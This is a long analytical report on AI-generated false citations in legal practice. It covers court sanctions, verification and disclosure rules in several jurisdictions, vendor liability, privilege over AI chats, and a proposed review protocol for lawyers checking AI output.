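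Under *Garr*, which binds federal courts in Delaware and Pennsylvania, receiving a document late would not excuse a signatory from investigating. The late receipt affected the punishment here, but not the finding that the lawyer had broken the rules. A signatory who has no time to open the cited cases is safest asking for more time or refusing to sign.

The National Law Review reports that a New York lawyer in litigation over a company called LiveVideo let other people use his electronic filing account to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One still contained an AI tool's line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court imposed a $10,000 penalty jointly on the lawyer and his client. After further filings with invented legal authority, it awarded the other side $85,056 in fees and costs. The lawyer was responsible even though others had done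 the work, because lending his signature was part of the misconduct.

### Opponents who miss the error

An opponent's lawyer may be the last person to read a citation before the judge does. In *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026), a lawyer gave a federal appeals court in Chicago two citations to nonexistent cases and a false quotation. The judges only admonished him, partly because he was contrite and the citations supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the judges were also troubled, though "to a lesser degree", that the opposing lawyers had missed the errors. The court did not create a duty to check an opponent's citations.

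Other opponents have also found such errors quickly. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and the defendants identified its invented citations and quotations in their reply five days later. Lawyers have a stronger reason to read a case that could defeat their client than one that supports an undisputed standard. The fee award in *Flycatcher* gives them another incentive, since Failla accepted that MacMull's investigation had saved the court time.

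Opposing lawyers can make the same mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reports that four lawyers, some on each side of a Mississippi case, failed to verify authorities in their filings. The judge imposed sanctions including fines, disqualification from the case and two-year bans on appearing in that court.

### Responsibility in England

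In June 2025, the High Court in London decided two cases together under the name *Ayinde*. In one, a junior barrister had cited five nonexistent cases against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had filed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist, in a claim for about £89 million. His client had done the research with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

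The court found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to prevent such errors, and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had done so. A US lawyer can face similar questions under Model Rule 5.1. The English court's warning is still useful because it gives whoever sets deadlines and buys tools a reason to worry about checking.

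### Errors by judges and consultants

Rule 11 does not apply to judges. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew a ruling that contained errors. They later told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity for Wingate's. Both courts had issued the drafts before the usual review. US judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so the parties' main protection was to notice the errors and ask for a correction.

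A judge can also adopt a lawyer's mistake. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two nonexistent cases, and the trial judge signed it, making the false citations part of a binding decision. The state's Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

Consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11. Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government, on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients, cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government said the report's recommendations had not changed. Deloitte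 answered for the errors under its contract, and its reputation suffered somewhat, but only because an outsider knew the literature well enough to recognise false references.

### Does a human signature secure quality?

Courts and professional bodies often treat a human signature as protection against AI errors. The argument behind this can be set out as five premises:

1. The signatory expects to answer for errors. Most lawyers probably do by now, given the publicity that sanctions have received.
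2. This expectation makes the signatory check. The experiments on accountability had mixed results, and Feldman filed another false citation after Failla had threatened him with sanctions.
3. The signatory has the time, skill and access to check properly. Local counsel who receive a brief on the day of the deadline may not.
4. Checking finds the errors. It usually exposes invented cases, but often misses subtler mistakes and omissions.
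5. Someone discovers any error that remains, and the signatory pays for it. In the debt file, the omitted defence might never come to light.

Requiring a signature removes errors only if signatories check properly and their checks catch the errors, so moderate weaknesses in both compound. If 80% of signatories check properly and their checks catch 80% of errors, the requirement removes only 64% of errors.

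Penalties may also be too small or unlikely to make checking worthwhile. Checking 60 citations at ten minutes each takes ten hours, which would cost $5,750 at the $575 an hour that Failla accepted for MacMull's work. If the only penalty were the $38,877.59 in fees, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check whenever the chance of having to pay was below about 15%. Lawyers also risk their reputation and their licence, and most presumably care about their clients, so the actual threshold is lower. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the client, who lost the whole defence in *Flycatcher*.

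The argument is stronger if the signature only has to identify someone who must explain the error and repair the harm, without requiring that person to catch every error. A client or judge can question a lawyer but can't usefully question software.

### Three objections and the replies to them

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. The term refers to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, but here the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had rarely practised.

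Lawyers usually have more control than those pilots. Feldman chose his tools, received a list of his errors and still did not read the cases. Williams notes that a lawyer, unlike a pilot, can examine the output before relying on it. Elish's objection is stronger when a firm tells a junior lawyer to use a tool and gives her an hour to finish a brief. The new lawyer in the Pennsylvania case was at fault for her research, but firing her did not fix a process in which nobody else read the cases. The judge criticised the senior lawyer for not using the mistake as a lesson.

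In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they depended on people overseeing algorithms well, though experiments suggest that people do this badly. He argues that human oversight can therefore make a faulty system seem acceptable, while officials and vendors avoid responsibility for choosing it. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the planned oversight works.

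Many of the algorithms that concern Green make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official reviewing such a prediction cannot look up the answer the way a lawyer can look up a citation. Green's objection is therefore weaker for invented cases than for omissions or complex judgements. His proposal would still suit a law firm, which could plant errors in its memos to find out how many its reviewers catch before it relies on their signatures.

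Williams makes a similar point about courts and bar associations. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks were not available, but still told lawyers to assess the reliability of their tools. Other guidance in the state directs legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, although they have few resources to do so. Certification under rules such as New York's Part 161 shows that a review took place, but not that it worked. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, but one of its lawyers still filed hallucinated material. Williams observes that the policy did not specify how much verification the tool and task required.

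Williams's objection is a fair criticism of rules that let lawyers check less when a tool is reliable, because a lawyer can't apply Opinion 512's standard sensibly without some idea of the error rate. But nobody needs an error rate to read every case in a brief, and doing so would have prevented the errors in *Mata* and *Flycatcher*. It would also be hard to accept the lack of an error rate as a defence from a lawyer who never opened the sources. The objection matters most for omissions and for work too large to check in full, because the lawyer then has to accept some risk without knowing how much.

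### What vendors owe

A lawyer or client who loses money because of an AI tool's mistake will usually find it hard to recover the loss from the tool's vendor. Vendors' contracts commonly disclaim accuracy, require users to verify the output and limit damages.

US product liability law offers little help. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products, and suggested that software might resemble the charts. A claimant could therefore argue that a legal research tool is a product. But US product liability generally covers personal injury and property damage, and a client who loses a lawsuit has normally suffered only a financial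 loss.

Warnings also help vendors defend against lawsuits. ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. In Skitka's experiment, people did not check any better when a "Verify" label was constantly displayed, so a warning may protect the vendor without helping users catch errors.

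Vendors take a greater risk when they promise too much. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. An order finalized in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. A law firm that bought a tool because the vendor promised hallucination-free citations might also be able to sue for misrepresentation, unless the contract excludes it.

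A business that passes AI output to its customers can be liable even if the vendor is not. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who was denied a bereavement fare because he had followed its chatbot's wrong advice. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The European Union has extended product liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the new rules, individuals can claim for injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. A client whose lawyer missed a deadline because of AI would still have to rely on the contract or on national negligence law.

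### The EU's human oversight duty

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

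These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act the month before. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, but generally not a law firm's AI research assistant. From December 2027, Article 14 would apply if a court used an AI tool on the debt file, but the debtor's lawyer could use a similar tool without that protection.

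Unlike Rule 11, Article 14 puts a duty on the developer before anything goes wrong, which partly addresses Elish's concern about blaming the nearest person. But it does not specify what share of errors human overseers must catch. A developer might try to comply by providing training material and a warning about automation bias. Regulators will have to decide whether that is enough, or whether the developer must test how often users notice a wrong answer.

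## What courts and clients must be told

A judge reading a brief, or a client reading a letter of advice, usually can't tell how much of it came from an AI tool. Courts and professional bodies have responded with four different duties, which lawyers often confuse. Suppose the creditor's lawyer in the debt file used AI to draft the complaint, with its wrong year for the last payment. The lawyer might have to tell the court:

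- that AI helped to write the complaint
- how it helped, for example that a named tool searched the creditor's records for the last payment
- that a person has checked the complaint
- that the complaint is wrong, because the account statement on page 31 shows the payment on 14 March 2021.

Only the correction directs the reader to page 31. A statement that AI helped doesn't help the reader tell an accurate complaint from a false one. A description of the method can help if it lists the documents the tool searched, because a judge might notice that the account statement is missing. A certificate shows that someone claims to have checked the sources, but not where the support is. Lawyers were giving page references long before AI, and a page reference for every claim is more useful to the reader than any of those three disclosures.

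A duty to correct has its own weakness, since it begins only when the lawyer knows of the error.

### US courts: from AI certificates to ordinary signatures

In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court filings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). A standing order sets out one judge's own requirements, and Starr's made lawyers certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Hundreds of state and federal judges have since issued their own orders or guidance.

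These orders differ in what they cover. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, which is one judge's order despite its title, requires a signature from everyone who helped draft the filing. It covers AI-drafted language even if a person later rewrote it. Judge Vernon Broderick in New York also requires a certificate, but Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, reads his as exempting AI used only for research, even though invented cases usually come from research.

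By contrast, the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) permits AI and states that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose its use, because their duties are the same whatever tools they use. The order created Part 161 of the court rules, in force since 1 June 2026, and offers a model rule that judges may adopt. Under that rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review the paper carefully, and their signature certifies that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious" cases, statutes or other material.

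A lawyer in Manhattan may therefore owe no disclosure to a state judge but owe a separate certificate to Broderick in federal court. State legislators may yet require disclosure in state court too. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* analyses a bill that would require an affidavit disclosing AI use in court filings.

The most demanding new rule covers every filing in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, whether or not AI was used. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing there will certify that a human has independently verified it. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), the person verifying it must have confirmed that the cited authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, that each authority supports its proposition, and that the filing complies with the relevant rules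 and ethical duties. The court's September proposal had covered only documents prepared with generative AI.

The Texas Supreme Court has drafted a narrower rule that also doesn't mention AI. Anyone signing a document under the rule would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The court expected the rule to take effect in October 2026 but had issued no final order by 1 December.

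A lawyer who cites a real case for something it does not support has not obviously broken New York's model rule or the Texas draft, although other rules may apply. The Tenth Circuit's rule covers this error directly. Charlotin's database contains hundreds of examples of this error, according to Demir. None of these rules requires the signatory to certify that nothing material is missing, which would be hard to do honestly because omissions are hard to find.

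The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026) points out that lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a case supports an argument. It recommends that the court confirm that a lawyer can verify a source properly and still lose the point. It also raises the question of whether using AI only to correct grammar would trigger the proposed rule. The court resolved that question by applying the rule to everyone.

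No national rule for federal civil cases mentions AI. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026) asked the federal rulemakers to add a certification to Rule 11, modelled on one from the Florida Supreme Court, so that judges would stop issuing standing orders to fill what they saw as a gap. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the rulemakers' October agenda recommended against an AI-specific certification because Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need. By early November, officials were moving slowly towards shelving the judiciary's wider AI project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

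### California

Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, in force since September 2025, regulates the courts' own use of generative AI. A court that lets its staff or judges use it must have a written policy that keeps confidential information out of public AI systems and requires reasonable steps to verify output and correct hallucinations. The court must tell the public about AI only if a work it releases consists entirely of AI output, so a notice that a clerk lightly edited would need no label. The rule covers judges' administrative work, and a separate, non-binding standard covers their decisions.

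The other measure would change the State Bar's rule on candour to the court. Demir reports that the Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. California's present rule forbids lawyers to knowingly misquote an authority. The proposed rule would also cover lawyers who never checked, which is sensible because few lawyers who file invented cases know the cases are invented. The California Supreme Court would have to approve the change.

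### England and Wales, Canada and Australia

Guidance for English judges says that lawyers normally have no reason to mention responsible use of AI, though a judge may ask them to confirm that they have independently verified their research. In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed that lawyers should still not generally have to disclose AI use in documents they take professional responsibility for, such as written arguments.

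The Council treated evidence differently. Lawyers would have to declare that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence in a witness statement for trial, and experts would have to explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks. The distinction makes sense because a judge can look up a case that a lawyer cites, but if AI has reworded a witness's account of a phone call, the judge cannot check it against the original evidence, which is the witness's memory.

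The Supreme Court of New South Wales has had stricter rules since February 2025. Its practice note bans the use of generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements, which must state that it was not used. Experts need the court's permission to use it. Anyone who writes submissions to the court must confirm in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and can't rely on another AI tool alone to check.

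Canada's Federal Court requires disclosure. Under its May 2024 notice, a document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content must say so in its first paragraph. No declaration is needed if AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made, and a declaration will not by itself count against the party. Ontario's provincial courts instead require whoever signs a factum, the written argument, to certify that they are satisfied every listed authority is authentic. Authorities from CanLII and official websites count as authentic unless someone shows otherwise, so signers know where to check.

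The rules differ as much in their reach as in what they require:

| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | Trigger | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York model rule | Lawyers and parties, if the judge has adopted it | Using AI for a paper filed in court or served on a party | Sanction or other remedial action |
| Tenth Circuit, from 2027 | Whoever signs a filing | Signing, with or without AI | The court may treat the issue as waived, strike the filing, or dismiss or affirm the appeal |
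| California Rule 10.430 | Courts | Allowing staff or judges to use generative AI | None stated in the rule |
| California State Bar proposal | Lawyers | Citing authority to a court | Professional discipline |
| English proposals | Lawyers and experts | Preparing witness statements or expert reports | The court's existing powers |
| New South Wales | Lawyers, parties, witnesses and experts | Preparing affidavits, submissions or expert reports | The court's existing powers |
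| Federal Court of Canada | Lawyers, parties and interveners | AI-generated content in a document | Costs, or removal of the document from the file |
| Ontario | Whoever signs a factum | Filing it, with or without AI | The court's existing powers |

### AI output offered as evidence

Filing rules concern what lawyers argue. Part 161 expressly excludes material that a party offers as evidence, such as a facial-recognition match or a program's output indicating that one artwork copies another.

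In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party might avoid that test by presenting an AI system's conclusion through a witness who only ran the system. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such evidence when no expert testifies.

The proposal has stalled. Public comments, accepted from August 2025 to February 2026, were mixed, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union said that courts were already admitting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not advance it, and its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer's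 *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output. It would require advance notice to the other side and, in all but exceptional circumstances, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under its explanatory note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An opponent could use those records to reach the underlying data, so they are more useful than a bare statement that AI was involved.

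Experts who discussed the draft with the committee in October struggled to separate AI from ordinary software, Baker Botts reports. The distinction is hard to draw because the draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition would cover a program that sorts emails by likely relevance, and might also cover a spelling checker.

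If the creditor in the debt file used AI to turn 10,000 pages of statements into a table of payments and offered the table as proof, an older rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 1006, would already require it to make the statements available to the debtor. The debtor could then compare the table with page 31.

The same committee is also considering deepfakes, realistic fabrications such as a recording of a conversation that never took place. Under its working draft of Rule 901(c), a party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee does not think this rule is needed yet. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge, though that figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged.

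Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the Attorney General proposed rules that would require a party offering AI-generated evidence to disclose the system, its training and the prompts, according to The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected that existing rules could already cover such evidence. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the final text would appear in November, but it was still pending in the middle of that month.

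### When a client must know, and when a client must agree

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to tell clients about some uses of AI, but not all. Lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks, and must follow any disclosure terms in the client's contract or guidelines. They must raise the subject themselves if AI affects the basis of the fee, or if its output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle. A client facing such a decision would reasonably want to know whether the lawyer is exercising judgement or deferring to a program.

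In the debt file, the lawyer made a significant decision, to drop the time-limit defence, based on the tool's answer. On this reading of the opinion, the lawyer should have told the debtor that the decision was based on the tool. The debtor might then have asked to see the payment record, or mentioned that the payment was in 2021.

Some AI tools learn from what users enter, so one client's facts could surface in an answer to somebody else. Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters information about the case into such a tool. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information it will receive and how others might use that information against the client. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough. The lawyer doesn't need consent if they only ask for general ideas and enter nothing about the client.

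Even if a tool does not learn from its users, the lawyer must read the terms of use and find out who can see the data and how long the provider keeps it. These terms affect accuracy as well as confidentiality. If a lawyer withholds the account statement because the tool is not secure, the tool has only the complaint to work from and will probably repeat the complaint's date.

ABA Formal Opinion 481, issued in 2018, also requires a lawyer to tell a current client about an error that is reasonably likely to harm the client, or serious enough that the client might reasonably consider changing lawyers. If the debtor's lawyer opens page 31 a month after dropping the defence, the lawyer has to tell the debtor, who may still be able to ask the court's permission to raise the defence. Opinion 481 does not require the lawyer to say anything if the lawyer discovers the mistake after the case has ended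 and the debtor is no longer a client.

### Fees

A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for hours worked. Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a drafting tool. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. Suppose the rate is $400 an hour. A memo that used to take five hours would have cost the client $2,000. With 15 minutes of prompting and two hours of checking, it would cost $900, including $800 for the checking.

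Flat fees are more difficult. The opinion says that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. But a flat fee also gives the lawyer a reason to check less, because each hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit. If a firm cuts its fee to reflect a quick first draft but forgets the two hours of checking, its reviewers will be under pressure to skip them.

Lawyers generally can't charge a client for learning to use AI, unless the client asked for that particular tool. They may pass on the cost of a tool that bills for each use if the client has agreed, but the cost of one built into the firm's ordinary software is overhead.

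### Can an opponent obtain the prompts?

A lawyer who tells a court how they used AI may reveal the client's secrets. US law protects those secrets through attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation and is strongest for a lawyer's opinions and strategy.

*United States v. Heppner* (February 2026) is the best-known ruling on AI chats. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing a fraud investigation, used a consumer version of Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. He did so without instructions from his lawyers and later sent them the results. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the chats. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them.

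Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use them for training and disclose them to others, including the government. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when he created them. Rakoff added that he might have ruled differently on privilege if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, since Claude might then have resembled an expert assistant working for them.

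In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan the same month, a magistrate judge refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, not as a person to whom she had disclosed anything. Work-product protection is normally lost only if the material reaches an opponent or is likely to, and typing into ChatGPT neither gave the material to an opponent nor made that likely.

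The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer in a civil case, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. But the judges seem to disagree about what it means to share something with an AI company. A strict reading of *Heppner* could also undermine the confidentiality of documents kept in ordinary online storage, whose providers reserve some similar rights.

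A lawyer's own prompts have a stronger claim to protection from disclosure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal judge held that the prompts lawyers had used to test ChatGPT before suing were opinion work product, because they revealed what the lawyers thought was worth testing. The plaintiffs had to produce the prompts and outputs they relied on in their complaint, but not those from their unsuccessful attempts.

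*Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March 2026) suggests a workable compromise. The magistrate judge protected a self-represented man's AI work from disclosure but made him name the tool, because he might have given it the other side's confidential documents. The opponent therefore learned which tool might have received its documents without seeing how the man was preparing his case. The judge also barred both sides from putting confidential documents into any AI service whose contract did not prohibit training on them.

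### The case for mandatory disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that judges and opponents have limited time, and that a label shows them which filings to check first. Writing the statement may also remind the filer to verify the work. And since a judge can ask about AI at any point, announcing the question in advance seems fairer. The National Law Review reports that in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer $2,500, partly for a lack of candour about using AI.

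The value of the label depends on how many AI users disclose. Suppose that 40 of 100 briefs are written with AI, and that false citations appear in 10% of those and 1% of the others. On average, 4.6 briefs will be faulty. If every AI user discloses, a law clerk who checks only the labelled briefs will examine four of the 4.6, or 87%. If a quarter disclose, the clerk will examine one of the 4.6, or 22%. The real figure would probably be lower, because people who don't check their citations are probably less likely to disclose.

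Canada's experience suggests that compliance is a serious problem. The Federal Court reportedly received only a handful of AI declarations in 2024, despite tens of thousands of new cases that year. The duty to declare covers only AI-generated text, so some AI users had nothing to declare, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why there were so few declarations.

The label also loses its value as AI becomes universal. If 95 of 100 briefs carry it, it saves the clerk five checks.

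### The case against it

Opponents of disclosure rules argue that existing duties are enough. The Fifth Circuit gave this reason when it dropped its proposed certificate, and it later sanctioned the lawyer in *Fletcher* without one. Courts can therefore punish errors under the old rules, but this doesn't show that those rules prevent errors. The count of AI errors passed 2,000 even though lawyers already had to read the cases they cited, but it also rose while hundreds of judges were issuing AI orders. These figures support neither side, because nobody seems to have compared error rates in courts with and without a disclosure rule.

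The objection that disclosure penalises honest users is better supported. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Students' trust in a professor who used it for grading fell by about 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by about 20%. Telling participants that a human had reviewed the work did not remove the effect. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so people who don't disclose it risk losing more trust than those who do.

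People apply the same penalty to medical advice. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions and varied only the supposed author. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had been involved, and they rated answers credited to a doctor working with AI no higher than those credited to AI alone. A lawyer who has checked every source may therefore lose as much credibility by disclosing AI use as one who has checked nothing.

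The results for legal advice are milder. Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT. People who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. Disclosure removed that preference, as people who knew the source were about equally willing to follow either.

None of these experiments involved judges, and lower trust is not necessarily bad. If AI-assisted briefs contain more errors, a judge should trust them less until someone has checked them. The studies did not measure the more important outcome, whether the label makes readers reject more wrong claims. The closest evidence is discouraging, since a constant "Verify" label made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator.

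The complaint that the line is unclear is the strongest of the three. Legal databases, email programs and word processors now have AI built in, and the official definitions are so broad that an honest lawyer might have to label nearly everything. Canada's test, which depends on whether AI generated content or only suggested changes, is clearer, but it does not cover a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases and types the citations by hand. A duty to verify largely avoids the problem, because it applies whichever side of the line a tool falls on.

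These findings give courts better reasons to require verification of every filing, as the Tenth Circuit will, than to require disclosure of AI use in some of them. Disclosure is easier to justify for evidence, because the reader may have no independent source to consult, and for clients, who can use it to refuse consent, question a fee or choose another lawyer.

California made a similar choice in medicine. Since 2025, clinics there have had to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read the message, but a patient who receives an unlabeled message cannot tell how closely anyone compared it with the medical record.

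## A review protocol from intake to signature

A lawyer who certifies that a person has checked a filing needs a routine that ensures the check takes place. We propose one with four stages: intake, questions, review and signature. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, but apparently not the whole routine in a law office. We assume the debt file has 55 pages, about the average for the Los Angeles cases that Worledge and colleagues studied.

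### Preserving the originals

The preparer, who will run the AI tool and draft the memo, first saves the file exactly as it arrived, makes it read-only and works on a copy, because even adding searchable text to a PDF changes the file.

The preparer then records a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 letters and digits. If someone changes 2021 to 2022 on page 31, the new code will look completely different. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that it was genuine or complete then. This check works only if anyone who can alter the file can't also alter the recorded hash. Re-saving a PDF can change its hash, so a different hash doesn't prove tampering.

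The third page of an account statement may be page 31 of the whole file, so people can cite the same page by different numbers. The preparer avoids this by stamping page numbers 1 to 55 on the working copy. *Response to ‘Increasing value and reducing waste in data extraction’* (Jap, Saldanha and colleagues, 2018) points out that a page reference works only for one version of a PDF, because another version may put the same text on a different page. It recommends keeping the source with the reference or linking the two. Stamping changes the file, so the working copy needs its own hash to identify the version the page numbers refer to.

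Finally, the preparer compares the scanned text with the page images, concentrating on dates, amounts and pages where the software found little or no text. The preparer also looks for gaps. If the statement's own page numbers jump from 3 to 5, the lawyer should ask for the missing page before anyone relies on the rest.

### Questions before answers

Before running the tool, the preparer lists the questions and the evidence that each answer needs. For the time limit in the debt file, the list might look like this:

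| Question | Evidence required | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| When did the creditor sue? | The court's filing stamp | The date beside the lawyer's signature |
| When did the debtor last pay? | An account statement or bank record | The complaint |
| How long is the time limit? | The current statute, and cases applying it | The tool's summary of the law |
| Did anything pause or restart it? | Later payments, agreements and the client's own account | No mention of it in the tool's answer |

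The second row tells the checker to find the account statement even if the tool never cites it.

A good list takes work. The Stanford team and its court partners revised theirs several times, but trained research assistants who applied it still agreed on the payment date and time limit in only 88% of cases. A law firm should expect its reviewers to disagree too.

The list can also go out of date. Some of the Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements, and a tool built around the old list would keep approving cases that those judges might reject. So each list needs a date and someone responsible for updating it.

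### Review and signature

The checker answers the most important questions from the file before seeing the tool's answers, since people who see an answer first tend to adopt it. In the debt file, the checker opens the account statement and writes "14 March 2021, page 31". The software then shows each of the tool's claims beside the page it cites. The checker marks every material claim as accept, reject or unsure, and records the page that settled the question, even if the tool cited a different one.

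Here, the checker accepts the filing date and the four-year limit but rejects the payment date and the conclusion "in time", which depends on the payment date.

An item marked "unsure" has to stay open until someone resolves it. In the Stanford trial, if a student had not finished a requirement within ten minutes, the website automatically marked it as satisfied. In an office, the same setting would approve any item that a reviewer ran out of time to finish.

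Before signing, the signatory rechecks the claims that would change the advice if they were false. The signatory resolves disagreements by reading the disputed pages, not by vote or seniority. In the debt file, the signatory agrees that page 31 outweighs the allegation and asks the debtor about later payments. If there were none, the memo advises the debtor to raise the time-limit defence.

### Who must have read what

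| Role | Task | Must have read personally |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Preserves the file, writes the questions, runs the tool and drafts the memo | The whole file if it is small, otherwise the index and every cited page; the tool's complete answer |
| Checker | Answers the key questions independently and marks every material claim | The source of every material claim, with its context; all the evidence on the question list, whether or not the tool cited it |
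| Signatory | Rechecks high-consequence claims, resolves disagreements and signs | The final document; every legal authority it cites; the evidence for every high-consequence claim; every "reject" and "unsure" entry |

The signatory's reading list is long because some of the reading can't be delegated. A California appeals court held in 2025 that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite in a court filing, according to LexPlug's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P. Case Brief*. A checker's note that a case exists and supports the argument would not satisfy that duty.

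### What the log shows

The log entry for the payment date might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When did the debtor last pay? |
| Checker's own answer | 14 March 2021, page 31 (recorded at 10:12) |
| Tool's answer | 14 March 2022, page 2 (shown at 10:13) |
| Decision | Reject |
| Page relied on | 31, page image viewed |
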